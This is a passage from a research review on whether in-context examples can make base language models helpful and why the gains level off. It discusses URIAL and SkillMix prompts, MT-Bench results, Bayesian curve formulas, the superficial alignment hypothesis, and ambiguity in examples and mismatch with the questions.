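| 64 | 50% | 99.3% | 99.97% |
| 144 | 98.2% | 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Between 16 and 144 examples, the log odds rise by 8 in every column. That adds 96 percentage points to the probability when b is −8, but less than 2 points when b is 0. An experimenter who measured only the probability might conclude that the model had stopped learning in the second case, though evidence was accumulating at the same rate in both.

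The strength of the evidence, γ, matters as much as the starting point, b. With α = 0.5, N* equals (b/γ)², so doubling γ cuts the number of examples to a quarter, just as halving b does. An early plateau therefore does not prove that a behavior was likely from the start. A few very clear examples would also produce one, as with Gemini's switch to the Tifinagh script.

The best evidence for the formula comes from the persona tests, where steering shifted the curves about as predicted and traits with higher prior odds sometimes leveled off earlier. But those tests measured one-word answers, and nobody appears to have estimated b for general helpfulness. The closest substitute is how well base models answer requests without examples.

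### How helpful base models are without examples

Whether the model is already helpful depends heavily on how a program draws text from it. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the decoding settings determine how the program picks one. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token. At temperature 1 it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so it sometimes takes an unlikely one. A repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared.

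Lin and colleagues tested URIAL at temperature 0 with a repetition penalty of 1.15, whereas MT-Bench normally uses no penalty and a temperature that varies with the topic. When Zhao and colleagues gave the base version of Mistral-7B-v0.2 the same settings as Lin but no examples, its first answers scored 6.61, compared with 7.00 with the URIAL prompt. The prompt thus closed only about a quarter of the gap between the base model without examples and the official instruction-tuned version, and part of URIAL's apparent success came from the decoding settings.

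Temperature affected the base model most. With URIAL, the score was similar at every setting except sampling from all possible tokens at temperature 1. The tuned model did about equally well at all settings. Base models are probably more sensitive because they usually rank a sensible continuation first but also give some probability to many others, such as a second question or a change of subject. Sampling one unlikely token can then send the rest of the text in another direction. A low temperature avoids most of these turns, and a few examples make them less probable. Both work only if the model already ranks the helpful continuation near the top.

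Base models look much less helpful on AlpacaEval 2.0, where Zhao and colleagues' two models won only about 3% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo when given no examples. The results may differ partly because an MT-Bench judge can give a passable answer 6 points out of 10, while the same answer would usually lose to GPT-4 Turbo. Together, the scores suggest that these models often gave a usable answer but seldom a very good one. They probably start closer to the middle column of the table than to the right-hand one, in which case most of the gain would still come within the first few dozen examples.

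Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, also got much better answers from base models by changing only how they sampled text. Their method raises the probability of each complete answer to a power greater than 1, which favors answers that are likely as a whole. A low temperature sharpens the choice one token at a time, which can give a different result. Suppose one answer begins with "a" and has probability 0.4, while three others begin with "b" and have probability 0.2 each. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers gives "a" a weight of 0.16 and "b" a total weight of 0.12. Squaring the probabilities of the first token gives "a" 0.16 and "b" 0.36, which favors "b" even though the most probable answer begins with "a".

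No program can compute these weights for every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate them. Their program writes a draft, rewrites it from a randomly chosen point, and keeps or discards the new version depending on how probable the two versions are. This takes more computing time but no examples or training.

On a set of mathematics problems, the method came close to matching reinforcement learning, in which a model practices and receives rewards for correct answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0 it did better than the trained models, but this is less impressive because those models had been rewarded for mathematics rather than trained as general assistants. The result does show that a base model can write a good deal that ordinary sampling does not bring out.

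### Does assistant training mostly select a style?

If base models already know how to help, the training that turns them into assistants may not teach them much either. Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed this in 2023 as the superficial alignment hypothesis. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) quotes the hypothesis as stating that a model acquires its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pre-training", and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with users. The original evidence was that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples could make a base model follow instructions well. Lin and colleagues' success with three examples in a prompt seemed to strengthen the case.

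Critics have challenged the hypothesis in two ways. Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025), as described by Vergara-Browne and colleagues, argued that if a base model already had the abilities, a little fine-tuning should bring out all of them. But on many tasks, performance kept rising as training continued. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) defined superficial knowledge as only what a model can do after training its final output layer alone, and found that this was not enough for school mathematics problems.

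Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the dispute comes from vague terms, and they propose a measurable definition in which a task's complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it. The program can use the base model without adding to that length, but everything else it needs, such as a prompt, training examples or new weights, counts after compression. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that a short program is enough for many difficult tasks once the base model is available.

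Some scores required only tiny programs. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the open model Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test on which none of the base models had scored above 29.6% without help. Fewer than 4,000 bits raised Olmo3-7B's BLEU score for English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4. Instruction following required a much larger program. Olmo3-7B's best score on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions such as a word limit, required about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes.

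The best method also changed with program length. Prompts worked best for the shortest programs, fine-tuning on selected examples for medium ones, and new weights for the longest. These results are consistent with both sides of the dispute. A very small amount of information can unlock much of what a base model can do, but the highest scores took thousands of times more, and a prompt was no longer the best way to supply it. The lengths are upper limits, since someone may find shorter programs that work as well.

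In models post-trained by their developers, increasing program length beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues take this to mean that post-training makes existing abilities easier to reach. But post-training also raised the best scores. For SmolLM3, a smaller open model, the best IFEval score rose from 49.6% to 70.5%. The developers had included training data for both tests in their post-training, so the higher scores may simply reflect training for those tests.

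Zhao and colleagues found a related difference between prompting and fine-tuning. On 25 reference answers, they compared the probabilities that different versions of Mistral-7B-v0.2 gave to each next token. With URIAL in the prompt, the model differed from the base model only over the first few tokens of an answer. Selection would produce this pattern, because the opening of a good answer already indicates what kind of text should follow. Fine-tuned models differed from the base model throughout the answer, even after training on just three examples.

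The newest test is in *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), which compared six open base models with their post-trained versions. The models judged whether a German text was written by a human or an AI, and whether statements, including negated ones, were true. Laubrock trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal states to see whether the right answer was present there, then compared the probes' results with the models' actual answers.

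The models usually had the information for both judgments, whether or not their answers reflected it. Several base models judged negated statements badly even though the probes were almost always right, and post-training fixed their answers. On authorship, post-training made the answers worse on average. Laubrock considers the results largely consistent with the hypothesis as it applies to the representation of the text, because training mainly changed how the models used what they already represented. But such a change can make a judgment much better or much worse, so it affects more than style. In the two models with checkpoints from each stage of training, the weights responsible for the change on authorship were in the early layers, not the last ones. Both judgments had only two possible answers, and free-form help may work differently.

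### What the starting point leaves unexplained

The starting point can explain when a curve levels off, but not how high. Suppose a model's answers score H on average when it is acting as an assistant and L when it is not. If p(N) is the probability that it acts as an assistant after N examples, the expected score is

score(N) = L + p(N) · (H − L)

As p(N) approaches 1, the score levels off at H. The values of b, γ and α determine how soon that happens, while H depends on what the model can do once it has identified the task.

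Zhao and colleagues' results by topic fit this division. The table shows MT-Bench scores, averaged over both answers in each conversation, for models prompted with URIAL's three examples and for the official instruction-tuned versions.

| Topic | Llama-3.1-8B with URIAL | Llama-3.1-8B tuned | Mistral-7B-v0.2 with URIAL | Mistral-7B-v0.2 tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 9.00 | 9.80 | 8.95 | 9.90 |
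| Writing | 7.60 | 9.20 | 7.98 | 9.40 |
| Coding | 4.35 | 6.40 | 3.80 | 5.45 |
| Reasoning | 3.95 | 5.70 | 4.50 | 6.50 |
| Mathematics | 3.25 | 6.50 | 3.35 | 3.40 |

With the same three examples, Llama scored 9.00 on humanities questions but only 3.25 on mathematics. It probably recognized both as requests for help but could not do the mathematics. Yet its tuned version scored twice as high on mathematics, so either tuning taught it something new or the prompt failed to bring out an ability it already had. Tuning barely improved Mistral's mathematics score. Each topic has only ten conversations, so the smaller differences mean little.

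A model must initially be very unlikely to write in an unfamiliar author's style, yet in tests by Wang and colleagues, imitation hardly changed between 2 and 10 examples. A low starting probability does not guarantee that more examples will keep helping, since the model may be unable to work out the style from them or to reproduce it.

Treating helpfulness as a single behavior that is either present or absent is also a simplification. A helpful answer has to be relevant, correct, clear and suitably detailed, and each of these qualities could have its own starting odds. A model might settle into the right format after one example but need hundreds to get the level of detail right. A judge's overall score would then combine several curves, and a small late rise in one of them could be hard to distinguish from noise. Bigelow and colleagues list the restriction to binary concepts as a limitation.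 Their formula predicted the results well in a test with three permuted sentiment labels, but they again tracked the probability of one target label.

Arora and colleagues derived a different Bayesian formula, which has a place for the height of the plateau. In its simplest form there are two possible tasks with prior probabilities w₁ and w₂. The first task gives each example a probability of q₁, and the second gives it q₂. After n examples, the probability of the next one is

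p(n) = (w₁q₁^(n+1) + w₂q₂^(n+1)) / (w₁q₁^n + w₂q₂^n)

If q₁ is larger than q₂, the result approaches q₁ as n grows. The priors affect only how soon the curve levels off. The derivation assumes all the examples are identical, which is a reasonable simplification for yes-or-no answers but a poor one for varied requests and long replies.

The two formulas also differ in how evidence accumulates. In Arora and colleagues' formula, the log odds grow in proportion to n, as they would for an ideal learner. Bigelow and colleagues slow that growth with a factor of N^(1−α), which they added to match the power law that other researchers had observed. The slowdown therefore describes how models behave and does not follow from Bayes' rule.

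How well the formula fits does not settle whether models reason in this way. On real models, the formula from Arora and colleagues fitted about as well as curves with no Bayesian derivation. The Bayesian formula had a clearer advantage in prediction. When they fitted each formula to the first 5% of the curves from small models trained on artificial text, the Bayesian one predicted the remaining 95% with an average error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law and more for the other two formulas. Arora and colleagues conclude that the behavior of real models is compatible with Bayesian learning, but they do not claim to have shown that the models are Bayesian.

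Laubrock also compared models with an ideal Bayesian judge, using stated probabilities instead of examples. Raising the stated share of AI-written texts from 50% to 80% should quadruple an ideal judge's odds that any given text came from an AI. The base models' odds changed by less than the ideal judge's, and most of the post-trained models' odds changed by more.

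## Do the examples fail to say what a helpful answer is?

A prompt can make clear that a request calls for a helpful answer without showing what kind of answer the user would prefer. The task is ambiguous when the examples fit several different ideas of what the user wants. One good free-form answer rules out much less than a label does in Banking77, the dataset of bank messages, where giving a message one label rules out the other 76.

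Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool sweater. One good answer says, in two brisk sentences, to blot the stain and then rinse it with cold water and wool detergent. Another opens with sympathy, lists six steps, and warns the user to check the care label and test the detergent on a hidden seam. The answers differ in length, tone and caution, and a prompt containing only the second answer does not show which of these made it good. Even if a grader says the second is better, there are seven possible explanations, because any one of the three features, any two, or all three could be the reason.

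This ambiguity lowers a model's score only if the model imitates one answer and the grader prefers the other.

### Slow gains or none

If most of the examples are ambiguous but a minority separate the possible readings, the score should keep rising slowly, because larger prompts contain more of the examples that help. For instance, a short answer to a simple question and a long answer to a hard one together suggest that length should depend on difficulty. But if every answer is long, friendly and cautious, a hundred of them show no more clearly than ten which feature matters, and the score should stop rising.

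Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, built an arithmetic test that can produce either curve. Each example shows two numbers and a result, and the model has to infer whether the rule is addition, subtraction or multiplication. All results are remainders after division by 17, and 5% of them are wrong at random. The numbers 0 and 0 give 0 under all three rules, so they are ambiguous. The numbers 2 and 3 give 5, 16 or 6, so they identify the rule. If λ is the share of identifying examples, each example raises the log odds of the right rule over either rival by an average of

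α(λ) = 5.41·λ

An identifying example therefore typically multiplies the odds by about 220, and an ambiguous one leaves them unchanged. The table shows the error in identifying the rule for an ideal learner and for small models that Tong and colleagues trained on the task.

| Identifying examples | Learner | 1 example | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Ideal | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
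| 25% | Ideal | 50.3% | 22.1% | 1.2% | under 0.1% |
| 25% | Trained | 66.0% | 55.8% | 28.7% | 4.8% |
| 100% | Ideal | 4.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 100% | Trained | 49.9% | 18.3% | 1.4% | 0.3% |

When a quarter of the examples identified the rule, the trained models kept improving well past 16 examples. The helpfulness curve rises quickly and then stops, which looks more like what would happen if the further examples were all ambiguous in the same way. The curve could also look flat for a while if very few examples were informative. If 1% were, about 61% of prompts with 50 examples would contain no informative examples, but only 8% of prompts with 250 would. Llama-3.1-8B's MT-Bench score did not rise even at 250 examples. However, fine-tuning on more of the same data kept raising scores, so the examples did contain further information of some kind.

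Tong and colleagues also compared ambiguous and identifying examples in two Qwen models, with 30 and 235 billion parameters. On a task that involved completing pairs of countries and sports, the larger model's accuracy fell from 26.5% to 20.2% as the number of ambiguous examples increased from two to eight, but rose from 42.1% to 60.2% with identifying examples. The results were less clear on a second task, which paired companies with people. The smaller model improved from 73.5% to 82.0% with ambiguous examples, and the larger one fell from 94.0% to 84.5% with identifying examples.

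### Which features a model copies

When examples fit two rules equally well, a model often follows a preference from its training. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave two versions of GPT-3 sets of 16 such examples. In one set, every review labeled 1 was a positive film review and every review labeled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the labels could depend on either sentiment or subject. The researchers then tested the models on reviews where the two rules disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews. Both models strongly favored sentiment. With toxic comments, they showed no clear preference between the possible rules.

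Free-form answers have many more features, and a model may copy one that the writer of the prompt never meant to teach. In *MedUPS* (2026), adding five examples that gave the answer without reasoning lowered accuracy on uncommon medical cases in every model but one. The researchers suspect that the models imitated the brevity of the examples and reasoned less, but they did not test examples that included reasoning.

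The researchers behind *RIDE* measured how much individual features carry over. They put 20 example answers, in their original and rewritten styles, into a base model's prompt one at a time and recorded how much each changed a judge's scores on a five-point scale. These are the average changes for examples of ordinary requests:

| Style of the example | Helpfulness | Depth | Engagement | Safety |
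|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.26 | +0.19 | −0.56 | +0.08 |
| Long | +1.60 | +0.42 | −1.47 | +0.07 |
| Human-like tone | +1.24 | −0.57 | +0.75 | +0.15 |
| Long, human-like and in three parts | +1.69 | +0.74 | +1.32 | +0.14 |

None of these styles improved safety much, but an example of refusing a harmful request raised it by about two points, with or without rewriting. A single example can thus change the length, tone or caution of a model's answers. If the same style suits every request, ambiguity about these features is unlikely to explain the plateau. Ambiguity could still matter if the best length or tone varies between requests, because one example cannot show how it should vary.

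### Answers to the wrong questions

Mismatched examples are a more direct test of what the examples convey. Zhao and colleagues repeated their test of altered examples with six examples, URIAL's three and the three their search found. The table shows the MT-Bench scores for the first answer.

| Examples in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct pairs | 7.81 | 7.43 |
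| Answers without requests | 6.98 | 7.02 |
| None | 6.25 | 6.52 |
| Requests with random answers from the same category | 5.49 | 4.63 |
| Requests with random answers from other categories | 4.36 | 1.50 |
| Each answer shifted to the next request | 2.13 | 5.59 |

With URIAL's three examples, the answers alone gave Llama 83% of the gain from complete request-answer pairs. With six examples, they gave only 47%. The three added examples raised the score by 0.86 points when the prompt included the requests, but by only 0.15 when it did not. Most of their benefit therefore came from how the answers fitted the requests rather than from a general style. The search for examples may exaggerate this difference, because it selected ones that scored well as complete pairs on the same test.

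Pairing each request with a random answer from the same category helps separate style from content. A coding request, for example, gets the answer to a different coding request, so the style is suitable but the content is wrong. With three examples, Llama scored 6.26 on this version, almost the same as with no examples, and 3.73 when the answers came from other categories. Zhao and colleagues conclude that correct content matters, but correct style matters more. The results with six examples are less consistent, since shifted answers lowered Llama's score the most, while answers from other categories lowered Mistral's the most. With so few examples, a few especially misleading pairs could decide which version scores lowest.

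Classification had given a very different result. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the correct labels in prompts with random ones, testing six models with up to 175 billion parameters on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. With 16 examples, scores fell by only 0 to 5 points. Even labels that were always wrong usually preserved more than 90% of the gain from examples, although one model, GPT-J, lost nearly 10 points on classification.

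Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most of the tests, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label directly. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mainly showed the models the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format. A few examples are enough for that, which may be why scores hardly rose beyond eight examples. Min and colleagues also suggested that correct outputs might be unnecessary in free-form tasks, but did not test this. Zhao and colleagues' results go against that suggestion.

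A likely reason for the difference is that a random label is still a possible answer. The model can keep its own idea of which messages are positive and use the prompt only to learn that the options are "positive" and "negative". A recipe is not a possible answer to a question about renewable energy, so such examples teach a different task, in which the reply ignores the request. Correct examples probably leave little doubt that an answer should address the request, so any remaining ambiguity concerns finer points of quality.

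The contrast with classification is smaller than it appears from the 2022 results. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* disputes how those results were interpreted and reports that predictions almost always depend on the labels in the prompt.

Wrong labels also reduce the accuracy of current models. Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, tested commercial models that receive a text and a list of options and return a probability for each option. The prompts contained the labeled examples most similar to each text. When 30% of the available examples had a wrong label that was easily confused with the right one, Jev's accuracy fell by 7.0 points and that of six other models fell by an average of 12.6 points. Using similar examples probably makes models more sensitive to wrong labels, because the models can copy the labels.

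### Better examples and written criteria

Better data raises helpfulness scores. Zhao and colleagues compared random examples from SkillMix with random examples from Evol-Instruct, a collection of 70,000 requests and answers of varying complexity. SkillMix gave both base models higher scores, whatever the number of examples. Three random examples from SkillMix matched or beat URIAL's three, while three from Evol-Instruct did worse than URIAL's.

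Evol-Instruct contains excellent examples. When Zhao and colleagues searched it for three examples to add to URIAL, Mistral's MT-Bench score rose from 6.99 to 7.68, higher than the 7.43 it reached with three from SkillMix. Random selection probably gives worse results because it also picks weaker examples. SkillMix's better data raised the plateau, but scores still stopped improving by about 30 examples.

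The plateau with SkillMix fits the idea that its examples are all ambiguous in the same way. GPT-4 Turbo wrote all the answers, so they probably share many features, and adding more would not show which features matter. The idea also fits Lin and colleagues' finding that replacing URIAL's three examples with three others changed Mistral-7B's average score only from 4.63 to 4.64, although both scores are near the maximum.

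Written rules could state what the examples leave open. Zhao and colleagues tested every subset of URIAL's three examples with and without its rules and found that the rules had no significant effect on Mistral's scores. Huang and colleagues found that the rules helped considerably when there were no examples. In prompts that kept URIAL's formatting, the rules raised the average score from 2.60 to 3.25 for Llama-2 7B and from 2.98 to 3.81 for Llama-2 70B. The rules and the examples therefore seem to give the model much of the same information.

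Safety was an exception in the smaller models. With the examples but no formatting, adding the rules raised the 7-billion-parameter model's safety score from 4.17 to 5.00 and lowered its helpfulness score from 4.36 to 4.25. The rules call for well-structured and comprehensive answers but don't specify when a short answer would be better, so they are a poor test of whether detailed criteria could change the plateau.

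More specific wording can help a lot in classification when the model can't already infer what the options mean. When Bodner asked Jev to choose among software tools with invented names, without giving it examples, it picked the right one 5.8% of the time. Adding a one-line description of each tool raised accuracy by 25.0 percentage points. With clear option names, descriptions made almost no difference. "Helpful" is an ordinary word, so a general description of helpfulness may also add little, but a grader's particular preferences could be as hard to guess as the meaning of an invented name.

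Si and colleagues compared several ways of resolving the ambiguity in their examples. The table shows how much each one increased use of the intended feature when the dataset's own labels followed the other feature. The percentages cover only test items on which the two features disagreed.

| Change to the prompt | Base GPT-3 | Instruction-tuned GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| An instruction naming the feature | −2.4 | +24.2 |
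| An explanation after each example | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Labels that name the feature's values | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Half the examples replaced by ones that separate the features | +18.6 | +21.1 |

Adding an explanation after each example helped the instruction-tuned model more than giving it eight examples that made the intended feature clear did, but even with explanations it followed that feature only about 64% of the time. Instructions didn't help the base model, which fits the small effect of URIAL's rules on base models. These models date from 2020 to 2022, though, and newer base models may make better use of instructions.

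### Pairs of good and bad answers

A worse answer to the same request can show the model what to avoid. Gao and Das (2024), in *Customizing Language Model Responses with Contrastive In-Context Learning*, tested this on questions from a cooking site and a Reddit forum, using the highest-rated reply as the good answer and the lowest-rated one as the bad answer. In the most successful version, the model first described how the good answers differed from the bad ones, then wrote its own answer with both the examples and its description in the prompt.

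On the Reddit questions, ChatGPT's answers with two ordinary examples were better than its answers without examples in about 64% of cases. With pairs and a description, they were better in 76%. On the cooking questions, ordinary examples brought no obvious improvement, while the pairs brought a small one. Pairs also did better than ordinary examples in prompts of similar length, so the gain did not come only from adding text.

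When Gao and Das used answers the model had written without examples as the bad answers, instead of answers from people, the results were as good and sometimes better. Such a pair shows how the model's usual answer differs from a preferred one, which a good answer alone does not show.

Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, used the same kind of comparison outside the prompt. They trained a small classifier to distinguish expert answers from the model's own, using only a few features of each answer, and then used it to score new answers. Choosing among several answers with this score improved the results, and so did training the model on the score. We can therefore learn which features matter from good answers when we have something to compare them with.

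None of these experiments shows that more informative examples change where performance levels off. Gao and Das used at most four examples and stopped adding them when the results no longer improved significantly. Nobody appears to have tested dozens or hundreds of contrasting pairs, or of answers with detailed explanations, on general requests.

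## Do the examples stop matching the questions?

Even an example that shows why its answer is good may help little with a different kind of request. When the examples in a prompt differ in kind from the questions that follow, the difference is called a distribution shift. Most classification and translation tests avoid it because researchers take the examples and the questions from the same dataset. Tests of helpfulness usually involve one. For example, Zhao and colleagues took their examples from SkillMix and their questions from MT-Bench, which has ten conversations in each of eight categories: coding, mathematics, reasoning, extraction (pulling facts from a supplied text), role-play, writing, humanities and STEM.

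A mismatch between the examples and the test questions could cause a plateau if a few examples are enough to convey what the two have in common, such as that a request should get a direct answer. Further examples would then add only features of their own source, which may be useless or harmful elsewhere. In translation, the effect of a mismatch varied by language. Bible verses helped much less than Wikipedia text in Oro, but almost as much in Efik.

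### The second turn

The clearest mismatch in the helpfulness tests is that the examples in URIAL and SkillMix all end after one answer, while each conversation in MT-Bench has a follow-up question. *Orca 2* (2023) notes that this question stays the same whatever the model answered first.

As Zhao and colleagues added more of URIAL's three examples to Mistral-7B-v0.2's prompt, the model's first answers in a conversation improved but its second answers got worse. Adding SkillMix examples lowered the second-answer score further, until it was below the base model's score without examples. The researchers suggest that the model keeps answering in the style of the examples instead of adapting to the conversation.

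The prompt's layout may explain why. URIAL puts every request under the heading "Query", and each example query is unrelated to the one before. A follow-up question appears under the same heading, so the model may treat it as unrelated too. Each added single-turn example would strengthen this pattern, which fits the continuing decline. If so, later examples still affect the model even when the first-answer score is flat.

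The weakness also appears in larger models. Zhao and colleagues compared nine base models using URIAL with their official tuned versions, and every base model was further behind on second answers than on first ones. For GPT-4, the gap was 1.0 point on first answers and 4.0 on second ones. Huang and colleagues also found that prompted base models did poorly in conversations, with the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2 beating the prompted 70-billion-parameter base model. In Zhao and colleagues' results, the 70-billion-parameter base model scored higher, 7.11 to 6.53, so the size of the problem probably depends on the prompt and the decoding settings.

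Some of the drop between turns is not caused by the examples. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.25 on first answers and 5.17 on second ones when it was given no examples. Newer assistants also score lower on later questions. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark built from patients' real questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that models partly recover on multi-turn mathematics problems when their own earlier answers are removed, because those answers can interfere with later ones.

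An instruction-tuned model can already hold a conversation, which helps isolate the effect of the examples. URIAL lowered the second-answer score of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 from 7.18 to 6.48, twice the loss on first answers. With the rules alone, the score was 7.15, so the examples clearly did harm, though part of the loss may come from following up on a weaker first answer.

### Adding a second turn to the examples

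If the mismatch causes the weakness, examples with follow-up questions should fix it. Zhao and colleagues extended URIAL's three examples to two turns. They also tried leaving URIAL's examples unchanged and adding two-turn versions of random SkillMix examples. GPT-4o wrote the follow-up questions and answers for the SkillMix examples. Some prompts separated the two groups with a line such as "Here are 3 multi-turn examples". The table shows the MT-Bench scores for the first and second answers.

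| Examples in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B, first | Llama-3.1-8B, second | Mistral-7B-v0.2, first | Mistral-7B-v0.2, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25 | 5.17 | 6.52 | 5.68 |
| URIAL, single-turn | 6.95 | 5.31 | 6.99 | 5.55 |
| URIAL, two-turn | 7.31 | 6.44 | 7.18 | 5.68 |
| Single-turn URIAL + 3 two-turn | 7.21 | 6.43 | 7.46 | 5.88 |
| The same, groups labeled | 7.22 | 6.71 | 7.20 | 6.31 |
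| Single-turn URIAL + 6 two-turn | 7.14 | 6.26 | 7.18 | 5.89 |
| The same, groups labeled | 6.89 | 6.33 | 7.24 | 5.78 |
| Official tuned version | 8.27 | 7.73 | 8.06 | 7.21 |

Extending URIAL's three examples to two turns, without adding more examples, raised Llama's second-answer score by 1.13 points. This is good evidence that the mismatch caused much of the weakness. Llama's best prompt, with three labeled two-turn examples, closed 58% of the gap between single-turn URIAL and the tuned model. Mistral benefited less. Two-turn URIAL only brought it back to its score without examples, and its best prompt closed 46% of the gap.

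The two-turn examples also contain more text, including answers by GPT-4o, so some of the gain may come from the extra answers. Practice with follow-up questions alone would not explain why Llama's first answers improved too.

Correcting the mismatch raised the second-answer score, but doubling the number of two-turn examples from three to six did not raise it further. The score fell in three of the four comparisons and was practically unchanged in the other. The experiment tested no more than six two-turn examples, so dozens might still help.

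Single-turn examples can also improve second answers if they are rewritten in a different style. In *RIDE*, three such examples raised the second-answer score of Mistral-7B-v0.1 from 5.44 with URIAL to 6.22, so the number of turns is not the only feature that matters, at least for Mistral. The same examples made almost no difference to Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B.

Labeling the groups raised both models' second-answer scores when there were three two-turn examples but had little effect with six. *Measured or Real?* (2026) provides clearer evidence that layout matters. It gave small models two solved questions before each question from ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test. When the solved questions were written into the prompt as plain text, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy dropped, to 36.6% under one wording of the instructions. Presenting them as earlier turns of a chat removed the drop and, in two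 smaller models, turned a loss into a gain. A mismatch between URIAL's headings and the chat format used in training may likewise have contributed to Mistral-7B-Instruct's losses.

### Which topics lag

If topic mismatch holds back prompted base models, they should lag most on topics missing from the examples. The version of URIAL that Zhao and colleagues print has three examples, on renewable energy, school arithmetic and deep-frying a turkey. None involves coding, extraction or role-play. The table shows how many points higher the official tuned versions scored than the base models with URIAL, averaged over both answers.

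| Category | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3-70B | GPT-4 | Average of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 1.60 | 1.70 | 3.55 | 1.8 |
| Coding | 2.05 | 3.50 | 3.00 | 1.6 |
| Extraction | 2.83 | 3.55 | 1.18 | 1.6 |
| Reasoning | 1.75 | 1.30 | 2.10 | 1.5 |
| Mathematics | 3.25 | 3.55 | 0.82 | 1.5 |
| Role-play | 2.05 | 2.05 | 2.00 | 1.2 |
| STEM | 0.60 | 1.05 | 3.25 | 1.2 |
| Humanities | 0.80 | 2.00 | 4.02 | 1.2 |

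The average gaps are similar in every category, whether or not an example covers it. The gap in mathematics, which has an example, is about as large as the gap in coding, which has none. The gap in role-play is among the smallest. Extraction has no example either, yet Llama-2-70B, Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Mixtral-8x22B all did slightly better on it with URIAL than their tuned versions did.

Missing ability cannot explain all the gaps either. With URIAL, the base version of GPT-4 scored 5.93 on humanities, while the much weaker Llama-2-7B scored 8.08. Lack of knowledge surely does not explain GPT-4's lower score. Its answers to follow-up questions were poor overall and count for half of each category's score, so they may account for much of this gap. Ability probably matters more in mathematics, where even the tuned version of GPT-4 scored only 6.80.

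Matching the examples to each request tests this more directly. In Han's 2023 experiment, examples retrieved to match each request did better than random ones. *RIDE* reports a much smaller benefit for Llama-2-7B, which averaged 3.31 out of 5 with three fixed examples and 3.38 with the three most similar to each request. Rewriting the style of a fixed set raised the score to 4.16. But *RIDE* retrieved from only about 40 candidates, whereas Han had thousands, so many of its requests probably had no close match.

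### Matched requests also level off

A mismatch in the number of turns cannot explain why first answers stop improving. The first question of an MT-Bench conversation is a single request, like the SkillMix examples, yet the score on first questions still leveled off by about 30 examples. AlpacaEval 2.0 requests are also single-turn, and Zhao and colleagues found almost no gain on them after 10 examples.

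A mismatch in content could still contribute. SkillMix combines skills at random, so a larger sample should cover more kinds of request. But the score did not keep rising between 30 and 250 examples, as it should have if the test needed kinds of example that were in the dataset but rare in small samples. SkillMix could instead lack something the test needs entirely, but that would not explain why fine-tuning on the same data kept improving both first and second answers.

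### Varying the breadth of the examples

More varied examples might prepare a model for more kinds of request. Testing this requires changing the variety of the examples but not their number. Xiao, Zhao and Huang (2025), in *The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, did this with four or eight examples, mostly using models from 2024. One method chose the examples most similar to each question. Another built a varied set of 100 examples, then chose the ones most similar to the question from that set.

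In one experiment, the questions came from PRM800K, a set of mathematics problems, and the examples came either from the same set or from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy averaged over four instruction-tuned models and both numbers of examples tested.

| Source of the examples | Most similar | From a varied set | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K, same as the questions | 48.7% | 46.7% | 46.4% |
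| GSM8K | 47.3% | 48.2% | 47.6% |

Variety lowered scores by 2 points when the sources matched and raised them by about 1 point when they did not. This suggests that narrow selection works best when the examples closely resemble the questions, as they often do in classification. The differences are small, however, and a matching source is not always an advantage, since random examples did better when they came from the non-matching source.

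A mismatch can do more harm as the number of examples grows. *EffiReason-Bench* (2025) includes tests with 1 to 12 worked solutions from a different domain than the questions. When the solutions were about mathematics and the questions about common sense, accuracy fell sharply as the researchers added solutions in one heavily abbreviated style. Accuracy was more stable with ordinary step-by-step solutions. The fall resembles the decline in second answers on MT-Bench, where the model also had more and more examples in a form that did not suit the question.

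Larger models seem better at using mismatched examples. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge*, gave models reasoning problems with solved examples from a different benchmark. On logical deduction puzzles, examples chosen by word matching from a set of formal proofs lowered Gemma 3 4B's accuracy by 19.3 points compared with no examples, but raised Gemma 3 27B's by 9.3 points. With more examples, the 27-billion-parameter model kept improving on the pairs of benchmarks where such examples helped, while the smaller models gave unstable results and sometimes got worse.

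The full helpfulness curves come from models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, a range where Liu and colleagues often saw mismatched examples do harm. A larger model might therefore gain from more examples before leveling off. But the base version of GPT-4 had the largest second-answer gap with URIAL, so size does not remove every kind of mismatch.

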